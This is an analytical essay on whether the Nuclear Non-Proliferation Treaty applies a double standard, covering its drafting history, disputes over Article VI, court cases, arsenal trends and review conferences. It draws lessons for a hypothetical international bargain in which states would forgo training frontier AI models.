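# Double standards in nuclear nonproliferation and what they suggest for agreements to restrain AI

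## What are the two bargains being compared?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments began signing it on 1 July 1968, and it came into force in March 1970. It now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty divides its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, which already had nuclear weapons when the treaty was written. All other members are non-nuclear states and have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, they can expect help with civil nuclear energy, and all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, promise in Article VI to negotiate on disarmament.

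An agreement like this is a restraint bargain, in which some states forgo a capability in return for benefits, promises or both. Governments could make one for artificial intelligence, in which a state would agree not to build the most capable AI models and would get access to other countries' models or some other benefit. Non-nuclear states have complained since the 1960s that the nuclear bargain is unequal, and they later added that the five nuclear-weapon states have been slow to keep their side of it. The United States might face a similar complaint if it asked other countries to forgo the most capable AI while promoting models that anyone can download.

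### The treaty, article by article

The treaty divides its members into two classes by date. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (full text in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). A country cannot become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty by testing a weapon later. India, which never joined the treaty, exploded a device in 1974 and still does not count as one.

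Article I bars the five nuclear-weapon states from handing nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping a non-nuclear state make or obtain them. It does not limit how many weapons the five build for themselves. Article II bars non-nuclear states from receiving, making or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons, and from seeking help in making them.

The inspection duty in Article III also falls only on non-nuclear states. Each must conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the international body in Vienna that checks civil nuclear programmes. These checks, called safeguards, cover all the uranium, plutonium and similar material in the state's peaceful activities and are meant to detect any diversion to weapons. Under the basic agreement, inspectors work from what a state declares. Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risk,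 recounts in Asterisk that this proved a serious weakness in the 1990s, when the IAEA learned of a covert weapons programme in Iraq. Stricter rules followed, but they apply only to states that accept them.

Article III does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. India, Brazil and Nigeria, among others, wanted the same inspections for everyone. West Germany, Japan, Italy and Belgium asked for less than that, but complained that foreign inspectors in their reactors would put their industries at a commercial disadvantage. The United States responded with a voluntary offer, which the Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (1999) describes from an insider's perspective in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson announced that the IAEA could inspect American nuclear activities, except those with direct national security significance,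 once safeguards under the treaty applied to others. Britain made a similar offer three days later. The Soviet Union did not conclude such an agreement until 1985, and the IAEA has had money to inspect only a few plants in the nuclear-weapon states.

Article IV contains the main material benefit. It gives all parties an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits them to "facilitate" the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Mexico had wanted the nuclear powers to accept a "duty" to share technology. Its ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, argued that countries which permanently gave up certain experiments deserved the scientific results of those that others continued. The United States and the Soviet Union both refused the word "duty", and the weaker "facilitate" was a compromise. Article V also promised non-nuclear states cheap access to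 peaceful nuclear explosions, for uses such as digging canals, but this benefit proved worthless. According to Timerbaev, no state ever officially asked for such an explosion.

For most members, the largest benefit was that their neighbours would also forgo nuclear weapons. The security analyst Harries (2015) argues in *Disarmament as Politics* that most countries, most of the time, have found the spread of nuclear weapons a far greater threat than the injustice of a treaty that lets some states keep them. American allies in Europe and Asia had another reason to accept the treaty, since the United States had promised to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary.

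Under Article VI, each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on three subjects: steps to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", steps towards nuclear disarmament, and a treaty on "general and complete disarmament", which would cover conventional forces as well. The article sets no number of warheads to cut and no deadline for cutting them. "At an early date" applies only to ending the arms race, and no date is specified. On the face of the text, the parties owe a sincere effort to negotiate, and this duty falls on all of them, including states that have no nuclear weapons.

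Article X of the treaty allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It also set a first term of 25 years, after which the members would decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for fixed periods. In 1995 they chose to extend it indefinitely. Article VIII required a conference to review how the treaty was working five years after it came into force, and it allows a majority of members to call another every five years.

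### How Article VI entered the text

Negotiations took place mainly in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a Geneva body with five members from NATO, five from the Warsaw Pact and eight from neither alliance: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired it, and France left its seat empty.

The UN General Assembly adopted the committee's mandate, Resolution 2028, *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1966), on 19 November 1965. It contains five principles for a treaty, which the Brazilian diplomat Duarte reprints in *Unmet Promise* (2018). One calls for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between the nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Another makes the treaty a step towards disarmament, particularly nuclear disarmament. For the next two years, the eight non-aligned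 members relied on both principles to argue that if they were to renounce nuclear weapons, the states that had them should accept a strong commitment to disarm.

The first American and Soviet drafts, in 1965, mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, which carries no specific obligations. Egypt's delegate proposed a separate disarmament article in March 1966. In August, the eight jointly declared that the treaty should include or be accompanied by concrete steps to halt the arms race and reduce stockpiles. India and Sweden proposed versions of a "package deal", in which the promise not to acquire weapons would depend on agreement to specific measures: a ban on all nuclear tests, an end to the production of uranium and plutonium for bombs, and cuts in the American and Soviet arsenals.

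The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union replied that insisting on these measures would make a treaty impossible. Some of the states that most wanted disarmament came to accept this. Castañeda said that requiring specific steps in the near future would be "tantamount to opposing the very existence of a nonproliferation treaty". Sweden's ambassador, Alva Myrdal, conceded that a state could hardly commit itself legally to reaching an agreement whose terms nobody yet knew. India disagreed and rejected the treaty.

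The superpowers still needed other countries' votes. In April 1967 Henry Owen, head of policy planning at the US State Department, wrote of a "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status" among the countries that would have to sign. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) includes his memorandum in its collection of declassified papers. The joint American-Soviet draft of August 1967 nevertheless had no disarmament article. Mexico proposed one the following month, and its wording changed considerably before the treaty was final.

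| Draft | Who must negotiate | How fast | On what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, September 1967 | Each nuclear-weapon state | "With all speed and perseverance" | A test ban, an end to weapons manufacture, liquidation of stockpiles, removal of weapons and delivery systems from arsenals, general disarmament |
| United States and Soviet Union, January 1968 | Every party | No words on speed | The arms race, disarmament, general disarmament |
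| Final text, 1968 | Every party | "At an early date", for the arms race only | The arms race, nuclear disarmament, general disarmament |

Burr's documents show why the phrase about speed disappeared. In September 1967 the American delegation in Geneva warned that the phrase might allow other states at review conferences to "charge nuclear powers with failure" to meet their obligations. The American negotiator, Adrian Fisher, would have preferred stronger language in the preamble and no article at all. His Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, saw no harm in an article, since the two of them would be negotiating in Geneva for years anyway. In February 1968 Sweden proposed adding "at an early date" and inserting "nuclear" before "disarmament", and both changes went into the final article. The State Department wanted to accept them mainly "to line up non-aligned support". Romania asked for an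 obligation to take concrete measures within five years, but the Soviet Union rejected this at a Warsaw Pact meeting that March.

The drafters created an expectation of disarmament but no means of enforcing it. Both sides took the expectation seriously. Fred Mulley, the British minister, told the committee that "without some progress in disarmament the non-proliferation treaty will not last". British officials planned to present the review conference to West Germany as a chance to "hold a pistol to the heads" of the nuclear powers. Myrdal asked what would happen if a review found the record unsatisfactory, and nobody had an answer. Sweden tried and failed to make lack of progress on disarmament an explicit ground for leaving the treaty. Castañeda called the clause he had introduced an "imperfect obligation". Harries concludes that Article VI mainly gave the non-nuclear states an acknowledgement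 that their unequal position would be temporary.

The 25-year term served a similar purpose, though the pressure for it came largely from American allies. Both superpowers had wanted a treaty without an end date, and West Germany and Italy objected hardest. The Italian ambassador likened a permanent treaty to an "iron corset" and asked for one of steel, which would bend a little. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for every state that did not give notice to leave. The superpowers instead offered 25 years, after which the parties would vote on how long to extend the treaty but could not choose to let it lapse.

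The committee never reached consensus. In March 1968 the two chairmen sent their draft to the General Assembly on their own authority. After further changes, the Assembly commended the treaty on 12 June by 95 votes to 4. India and Brazil were among the 21 countries that abstained.

### A restraint bargain for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models count changes as better ones are developed. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer produces by training, which means running an enormous computation over text and other data on specialised chips. US officials have also used a fixed threshold of 10 billion parameters for what they call a "dual-use foundation model", and a model can stay above such a threshold long after it has stopped being among the most capable.

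A developer has to decide who gets a model's weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model and modify it. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and users send requests to its service. Access to a closed model can be narrow or broad. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, describes "structured access," in which rules would determine who may run a model, who may train it further for a special purpose and who may build products on it. The important difference for a government that depends on a model is that the developer can cut off access to a closed model but cannot take back weights that people have already copied.

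In the AI bargain, a state promises not to train frontier models, though it could still use AI and presumably train smaller models. In return it receives access to others' frontier models, or something else it values, such as computing power, technical help or a say in the rules. These terms would combine the roles of Articles II and IV. A counterpart to Article III would have to let inspectors confirm that nobody was training a forbidden model, most likely by monitoring large computing centres. Robichaud thinks inspectors could find these centres but would struggle to tell what the machines inside were doing. The counterpart to Article VI would be a promise by the states that keep frontier AI to accept limits of their own, though a bargain could leave this out.

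No such AI treaty exists. In May 2023 the founders of OpenAI suggested borrowing from the nuclear regime, writing that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. But an inspectorate is only one part of a bargain, and it is still hypothetical who would give up what, and what they would get in return.

A government weighing such an offer would compare it with what it could get without joining. Without joining, a country that could never afford to train a frontier model may get little more than what others sell or publish. Open-weight models improve that alternative for every country, because a state can download them without promising anything.

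### Complaints and legitimacy costs

A recurring complaint in the nuclear case is that states demanding restraint apply a double standard, because they exempt themselves or their friends, or don't keep their own side of the bargain. Governments can make this charge for decades and still comply. A legitimacy cost is cooperation that others withhold, delay or demand more for because they think a rule is unfair. Criticism or a warning alone doesn't count. In 2026 Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the five nuclear-weapon states that if they neglected disarmament, they were wrong to expect others to keep their non-proliferation promises. She was predicting a legitimacy cost, but whether one has occurred depends on what governments did next.

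It is hard to tell how much harm the treaty's unfairness did, because states also had other reasons to refuse or delay signing. India refused to sign and objected to the treaty's imbalance, but by Harries's account it was already moving towards a weapon in the mid-1960s, and it might have stayed out of a fairer treaty as well. Japan told the General Assembly in 1968 that the treaty would lack a moral basis unless the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and it did not sign when the treaty opened for signature. That delay counts as a result of the treaty's weak legitimacy only to the extent that unfairness caused it, and Japan was also worried about its nuclear industry.

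Concessions can be easier to trace. American officials proposed opening civil nuclear plants to the IAEA if the offer would greatly help win acceptance of Article III, so a complaint about unequal treatment modestly increased what the United States had to offer for agreement. For AI, the same test is whether perceived unfairness leads a government to demand more. If a government denounces an American double standard but signs, admits inspectors and asks for nothing extra, the double standard has not made agreement harder to reach. It has if the government holds out for more computing power because it finds the terms unfair, but not if it holds out because it wants its own frontier model, even if its speeches are identical in both cases.

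## What was the double-standard complaint, and was it justified?

Governments that accuse the five nuclear-weapon states of a double standard may mean any of four things. Some object that the treaty gives states unequal rights. Some accept the unequal rights but say the five have not kept their Article VI promise to negotiate on disarmament. Others complain that powerful states enforce the rules against rivals and relax them for friends. And some point out that the five call nuclear weapons essential for themselves and too dangerous for anyone else.

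Diplomats often make several of these complaints in one speech, but each needs its own evidence and calls for a different remedy. If the United States and Russia halved their arsenals, they would partly address the complaint about Article VI, but not the complaint that the United States tolerates Israel's weapons.

### Unequal rights

India has objected to the treaty's unequal rights since refusing to sign it in 1968. A few months after India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, defended the tests in Foreign Affairs. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Singh (1998) wrote that India could not accept a regime that "arbitrarily divided nuclear haves from have-nots". India wanted either disarmament by everyone or equal security for everyone. Singh used "apartheid" to describe unequal protection as well as the special status of the treaty's five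 recognized nuclear powers. By his account, nuclear powers protected Europe, the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia, but not Africa or southern Asia.

Singh argued that by extending the treaty indefinitely in 1995, its members made the five arsenals permanently legitimate, and that India could no longer be content with an undeclared ability to build weapons. He objected similarly to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which would forbid all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature after the five had conducted more than 2,000 tests, and it cannot come into force until India and 43 other named countries join.

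Nobody disputes that the treaty gives states unequal rights, and its cut-off date awkwardly separates China from India. China, which had fought a war with India in 1962, qualified as a nuclear-weapon state because it exploded its first device in October 1964, while India tested too late to qualify.

Whether this was unjust depends on what else was possible. In 1968 none of the five was willing to give up its own weapons, and a treaty that let every country have them would not have stopped nuclear weapons from spreading. The non-nuclear members also chose to join, mostly for their own security. India did not join, and as Singh pointed out, its tests broke no treaty. The unequal rule still affected India, because exporting countries used the treaty's categories to decide who could buy reactors and fuel.

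The complaint does not explain why India tested. Singh himself called national security India's "lone touchstone". A critic in the South Asian magazine Himal denied that the argument about apartheid influenced the decision, and thought India was militarily safer in 1998 than ten years earlier. The objection to the rule can still be correct even when a government raises it for convenience.

### Exceptions for friends

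Singh also complained that nuclear powers could let weapons technology reach their "preferred clients" without penalty. His main example was China's help to Pakistan, which he said the United States had tolerated. In the 1980s Washington, which was working with Pakistan against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, denied that Pakistan had crossed the nuclear threshold. In the 1990s the Clinton administration was still willing to certify that China was not spreading nuclear technology.

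Seven years after Singh's essay, India began to receive an exception. In July 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that their countries would trade in civil nuclear technology. This trade was blocked by American law and by the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries formed in response to India's 1974 test. Since 1992 the group had required buyers other than the five nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear activities. Congress changed the law, and in September 2008 the group waived its rule for India alone. India opened a list of civil reactors to inspectors and kept its weapons and the plants that supply them.

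Supporters of the deal argued that inspectors would see more of India's programme than before, and that India, unlike Pakistan, had not supplied weapons technology to other countries. Both points have some force, but India was still allowed to qualify for this trade without renouncing nuclear weapons, as non-nuclear states had done. This is the clearest of the disputed cases because the suppliers suspended a general rule for one named country.

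Israel has also stayed outside the treaty, and it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), published by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, estimates that it has about 90 warheads. President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an unwritten understanding about Israel's weapons in 1969, and American governments since then have not seriously pressed Israel to disarm. Yet the United States has imposed sanctions on Iran, and in June 2025 it bombed Iranian nuclear sites, over a programme that had not produced a weapon. The cases differ legally, because Iran promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and then violated its inspection agreement, while Israel made no such promise. But Israel's neighbours may think this makes the unfairness worse, since it suggests that a state does better by never joining the treaty.

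The dispute over NATO is about what the treaty means. The United States stores nuclear bombs in several European countries that are non-nuclear states, and some of their air forces train to drop them. Many non-aligned governments say this conflicts with Articles I and II, which ban transferring nuclear weapons to non-nuclear states. The United States answers that its personnel keep control of the bombs in peacetime, and that the treaty would no longer apply once the allies had decided to go to war. American officials explained this reading to Soviet negotiators before the treaty opened for signature, so they did not deceive their main counterpart. But countries that joined later, relying on the published text, had no part in that understanding.

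Russia criticised NATO's arrangement for years but is now building facilities for its own nuclear weapons in Belarus. Kristensen and Korda report that Britain plans to buy 12 American F-35A aircraft to join the NATO mission.

Under the AUKUS agreement of 2021, the United States and Britain will help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. American and British naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs. The standard inspection agreement lets a non-nuclear state take such material out of routine safeguards while it powers a submarine, though no state has yet done so. China calls the plan proliferation. The complaint of a double standard is weaker here than in India's case, because every non-nuclear state has the same right on paper. It would become stronger if the United States helped Australia use the provision and then opposed a similar arrangement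 for a country it trusted less.

### Essential for some, dangerous for others

Singh asked why deterrence would not work in India if it worked in the West. Western governments had often defended their own nuclear weapons as deterrents, and they have continued to do so. President Bush said in 2001 that nuclear weapons still had "a vital role to play in our security and that of our allies". Britain keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times, and in 2021 it raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260.

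A government can rely on nuclear weapons and oppose their spread without contradicting itself, because each additional nuclear state creates more pairs of countries that could fight a nuclear war and more places where an accident or theft could happen. These added risks give anyone who already considers the nine nuclear-armed states dangerous good reason to oppose a tenth.

But this argument is only about how many countries have nuclear weapons, and it does not show why Britain should be among the nine rather than some other country. Britain justified its weapons by pointing to a hostile nuclear power, and India could say the same after China's test. The complaint is justified against officials who say that nuclear weapons cannot make other countries safer, but not against those who say only that further spread would make the world as a whole less safe.

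### What Article VI requires

Whether the five nuclear-weapon states have broken their promise on disarmament depends on how strictly one reads Article VI. It can be read as obliging them to achieve nuclear disarmament, or only to try in good faith to negotiate it.

The strict reading of Article VI rests mainly on the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion from the UN's court in The Hague. The General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven on the main answer, and the president's casting vote decided it. The court answered that such acts would generally be unlawful, but that it could not say whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake. All 14 judges agreed that there was an obligation to pursue negotiations in good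 faith and to "bring to a conclusion" talks leading to complete nuclear disarmament. In its reasoning, the court described Article VI as "an obligation to achieve a precise result", which is more than a duty to behave in a certain way.

Christopher Ford, then a State Department official, argued for the narrow reading in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007). He noted that advisory opinions do not bind states and that nobody had asked the judges to interpret Article VI, so he regarded their remarks as an aside with little authority. He also pointed to the treaty's wording. Non-nuclear states undertake "not to" acquire weapons and "to accept" safeguards, while the parties to Article VI undertake only "to pursue" negotiations. Drafters who wrote the earlier articles so clearly could have written "conclude" here if they had meant it.

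The drafting history supports Ford's reading of Article VI, since the negotiators considered specific disarmament measures and left them out. He quotes the American negotiator Gerard Smith, who said that the article "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement". Ford also relies on the preamble, in which the parties say they want to ease international tension "in order to facilitate" disarmament, with nuclear weapons to be eliminated under a treaty on general and complete disarmament. He infers that the five nuclear-weapon states need not give up all their weapons before such a treaty exists.

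Ford's most persuasive argument is that if one government makes honest offers and another rejects them, it would be strange to find the willing government in breach for failing to reach an agreement. This makes the duty the court described, to "conclude" negotiations, hard to apply to any single state. Ford left open the possibility that the parties as a group might be in breach.

The law professor Daniel Joyner reached the opposite conclusion in a 2011 book, which treats the treaty's bargain as a contract. At a Carnegie Endowment discussion (2011), he argued that the nuclear-weapon states were in breach because their talks so far had been about arms control, which limits weapons rather than eliminating them. A reviewer for the Arms Control Association accused him of using facts selectively. In *Misinterpreting the NPT*, Ford (2011) called the book the "best legal case yet made" for such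 views, but thought it wrong on the key issues.

Joyner's distinction between arms control and disarmament matters even if one rejects the court's strict reading. A state could also fail the narrow test if it had promised to negotiate disarmament and never tried.

*The Origin and Interpretation of Article VI* (2008) replied to Ford that many of his arguments were sound if Article VI is read like a contract clause, but that the article was part of the treaty's central political bargain. On this view, a government could comply with the letter of Article VI and still fail to meet an expectation that had persuaded others to join. The Arms Control Association's *Disarmament* describes that expectation as progress whenever security conditions permitted, without a timetable.

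The narrow reading fits the text and its drafting history better, but it still leaves the five nuclear-weapon states with a real duty. Ford's own test is whether a state makes a good-faith effort towards negotiations, and he acknowledged that applying it means judging how serious a government is.

### The Marshall Islands cases

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States exploded 67 nuclear weapons, tried to get that judgment from the International Court of Justice by filing cases against all nine nuclear-armed states. The court can hear a dispute only if both sides accept its jurisdiction, and only Britain, India and Pakistan had done so in advance. India and Pakistan are not parties to the NPT, so the Marshall Islands argued that customary law, which can bind states without a treaty, imposed the same duty on them.

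In October 2016 the judges dismissed all three cases without considering whether anyone had negotiated in good faith. In the British case they held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because Britain could not have known that it was being accused. A Marshallese representative had told a conference in Mexico in February 2014 that states with nuclear arsenals were "failing to fulfil their legal obligations". But Britain did not attend the conference, and the speaker had not said what Britain specifically had done wrong. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote again decided the outcome, according to the International Court of Justice's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016). India and Pakistan won by nine votes to seven, according to the law firm Fietta's *ICJ declines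 jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*.

The Marshall Islands also sued in the United States and lost. In *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States*, Judge McKeown (2017) held for a federal appeals court that only the executive could carry out Article VI and that judges could not enforce it. McKeown wrote that ordering the government to negotiate in good faith would put the judiciary "in the role of nanny to the executive". The US government accepted that the treaty was legally binding and that a breach could have consequences under international law. None of these rulings decided whether a nuclear-weapon state had broken Article VI.

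### What happened to the arsenals

The arms race did not end "at an early date". The world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty opened for signature and roughly 70,000 at the peak in 1986. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a cap on the number of long-range missiles in 1972, but both then fitted more warheads to each missile. For nearly two decades, the non-nuclear states had a sound complaint about this part of Article VI.

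In 1987 the superpowers agreed to eliminate a class of ground-launched missiles, and in 1991 they agreed to reduce their long-range forces. That year both also withdrew many short-range weapons without a treaty. By January 2026 the world total had fallen to an estimated 12,187 warheads, less than a fifth of the peak. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles and available for use, and the rest were retired. Kristensen and Korda estimate the usable stockpiles as follows.

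| State | Position under the treaty | Usable warheads, January 2026 | Recent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Nuclear-weapon state | 4,400 | Estimate rose, partly because of new information |
| United States | Nuclear-weapon state | 3,700 | Roughly stable |
| China | Nuclear-weapon state | 620 | Up from 600 a year earlier |
| France | Nuclear-weapon state | 290 | Stable, with an increase planned |
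| United Kingdom | Nuclear-weapon state | 225 | Stable, under a higher ceiling |
| India | Never joined | 190 | Small increase |
| Pakistan | Never joined | 170 | Stable |
| Israel | Never joined | 90 | Stable |
| North Korea | Announced its withdrawal in 2003 | 60 | Growing |

Stockpiles of usable warheads now appear to be rising. The estimate for January 2026 was about 130 warheads higher than a year earlier, though part of the difference comes from a revised estimate of Russia's forces. The world total, including retired warheads, is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired ones. Kristensen and Korda think states may soon add new warheads faster than these two countries dismantle old ones. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their forces.

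The last treaty limits on the two largest arsenals have also expired. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, citing problems with how it was working, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026). In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to respect the limits for one more year while the two sides negotiated a replacement. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* reports that President Donald Trump declined and called for a "modernized Treaty" instead.

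When New START expired on 5 February 2026, the United States and Russia were left without agreed nuclear limits for the first time in more than fifty years (Chatham House, *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, 2026).

### The defence

The nuclear-weapon states' best evidence is the scale of their cuts. Ford puts the American stockpile's peak at about 32,500 warheads in 1967, just before the treaty opened for signature. The present stockpile is nearly nine-tenths smaller. The United States stopped making plutonium for weapons in 1988 and stopped testing in 1992, and by 2007 it had dismantled more than 13,000 weapons. It also agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russia's military stocks and have it diluted into reactor fuel. When Ford wrote, former Soviet weapons material supplied about a tenth of American electricity.

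Critics replied that the two countries were only discarding weapons they no longer needed after the Cold War. Ford answered that the treaty's drafters had expected disarmament to happen this way, since the preamble treats an easing of tension as making disarmament possible.

The same reasoning can excuse the lack of progress since. A nuclear-weapon state that disarmed while its rivals kept their arsenals would expose itself and the allies it protects, and some of those allies might then seek their own weapons. American officials also had specific reasons not to prolong New START. Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, complained that it left out Russia's much larger force of tactical weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. He called this an "intolerable disadvantage", according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’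 Treaty*. *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (Kimball 2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that true arms control now had to include China. By Ford's test, a government that sincerely seeks a wider treaty complies with Article VI even if Moscow and Beijing refuse to negotiate one.

Ford also pointed out that few non-nuclear states have made any effort towards general and complete disarmament, though Article VI binds them too. He argued that a duty to help end arms races must include preventing new ones, and that governments that do little about a suspected weapons programme in North Korea or Iran are therefore neglecting Article VI themselves.

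This is a strong defence of what the United States and Russia did between the late 1980s and about 2010, but a weaker one of what they have done since. Kristensen and Korda note, for example, that the United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for its navy, which it pledged in 1992 not to do.

The defence against this complaint is weakest for 2026. Chatham House reports that at that year's review conference, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states forced the removal of language calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. At the same time, they were pressing other countries over their nuclear programmes. Alexis Cudey, in BASIC's *A Broken Bargain*, objects that "demands for restraint travel only in one direction" while disarmament stalls.

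Each government can say that another is more to blame. Russia suspended New START, and the United States turned down the offer to keep the treaty's limits for a year. China has never accepted a numerical limit on its arsenal, and Ford wrote in 2007 that China's build-up already raised serious problems under Article VI. But the complaint is now justified against the five nuclear-weapon states as a group, even on the narrow reading, because a duty to pursue negotiations requires little more than the step that they jointly refused to have put in writing.

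## How did non-nuclear states use the complaint in negotiations?

Non-nuclear states have pressed the complaint about Article VI mainly at the review conferences, where treaty members try to agree on a final document that assesses the past five years and lists what to do next. The rules allow a vote as a last resort, but in practice members have insisted on consensus for any substantive document, so one government can block it. This lets non-nuclear states refuse to endorse a disarmament record they find poor, but it also lets the five nuclear-weapon states refuse any commitment they don't want. The treaty stays in force even if the members fail to agree on a document.

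In the treaty's first decades, disputes about disarmament largely decided how its review conferences ended. Non-aligned governments wanted the nuclear powers to ban all nuclear tests, and the conferences of 1980 and 1990 ended without a final document, mainly because of disagreement over that demand. Members disagreed about it in 1985 too, but they adopted a final document that recorded both positions. According to Chatham House, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to get that result, even though their arsenals were near their Cold War peak and Israel had destroyed an inspected reactor in Iraq.

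### What the nuclear powers paid for a permanent treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's first term ended in 1995, and its members had to decide how long to extend it. The treaty might have expired after a single fixed extension, while a series of fixed periods would have required a new decision at the end of each. Indonesia and several other non-aligned states favoured successive 25-year periods. The nuclear powers and their allies wanted an indefinite extension, after which non-nuclear states could never again make the treaty's survival depend on disarmament.

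Supporters of an indefinite extension probably had enough votes. Canada had collected the signatures of more than 100 of the roughly 175 governments attending, and they needed only a simple majority. But a contested vote would have left dozens of countries permanently bound by a decision they had opposed, and the treaty's main backers wanted to avoid that. South Africa, which had recently dismantled its own small arsenal, suggested pairing the extension with a list of disarmament goals and a stronger review process. The conference's president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, built a package around this idea, and the members adopted it on 11 May without a vote.

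The list set a deadline of 1996 for a treaty banning all nuclear tests. It called for immediate negotiations to ban the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons, and for "systematic and progressive efforts" by the five to reduce their arsenals. It also endorsed the inspection rule for nuclear exports that suppliers later waived for India. A separate decision added preparatory meetings in the three years before each review conference, so that the five would have to answer for their record more often.

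Arab governments wanted action on Israel, which had not joined the treaty. Rauf (2026), a former IAEA official, writes in *The Bomb Wins Again* that a resolution on the Middle East was essential to getting them to agree to the extension. The United States, Britain and Russia sponsored the resolution, which called on every state in the region to join the treaty, accept inspections, and take practical steps towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It did not name Israel, though Israel soon became the only state in the region outside the treaty.

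China tested a weapon within days of the extension, and France resumed testing a few months later. Negotiators still finished the test-ban treaty on time, in September 1996, but it is not in force because eight of the countries that must ratify it have not done so and a ninth, Russia, has revoked its ratification. Rauf's list of the nine includes the United States and China, but also Egypt and Iran, which have been among the loudest critics of the nuclear powers. Serious negotiations on uranium and plutonium never started, and Israel has neither joined the Nonproliferation Treaty nor opened all its facilities to inspectors.

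The non-nuclear states had given up their best bargaining position in exchange for promises. The 1995 extension took effect at once, whether or not the promises were kept, so when they lapsed, the non-nuclear states had nothing comparable left to withhold. They could still refuse to agree to a final document, but the nuclear powers could do without one.

### The thirteen steps

Non-nuclear states did better at the next conference, in 2000, than this weak position would suggest. Two years earlier, Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden had helped to form the New Agenda Coalition, which campaigned for faster disarmament. The coalition included Western democracies as well as non-aligned states, and its diplomats negotiated directly with the five nuclear-weapon states. They asked for an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate nuclear arsenals and for accelerated negotiations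 over the following five years. The five accepted the undertaking but not the accelerated negotiations.

The undertaking became one of thirteen "practical steps" for carrying out Article VI. Other steps were much more specific than anything the five had accepted before, and a government could check whether they had happened. Several of these had failed by the next conference.

| Step agreed in 2000 | Position by 2005 |
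|---|---|
| Bring the test-ban treaty into force soon | The US Senate had rejected it in 1999, and President Bush did not ask for another vote |
| No test explosions in the meantime | All five complied |
| Negotiate a ban on producing weapons material within five years | Negotiations had not begun |
| Bring the START II treaty into force, conclude START III, and preserve the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences | The United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002, Russia then abandoned START II, and nobody negotiated START III |
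| Make reductions irreversible | A 2002 treaty between the United States and Russia let both store the warheads they removed from service |

The Bush administration did not regard these failures as a breach of Article VI. It pointed to the 2002 treaty, under which each side would cut its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. It treated the thirteen steps as a political statement from an earlier period, and in 2002 American diplomats told a preparatory meeting that the United States no longer supported some of the conclusions reached in 2000.

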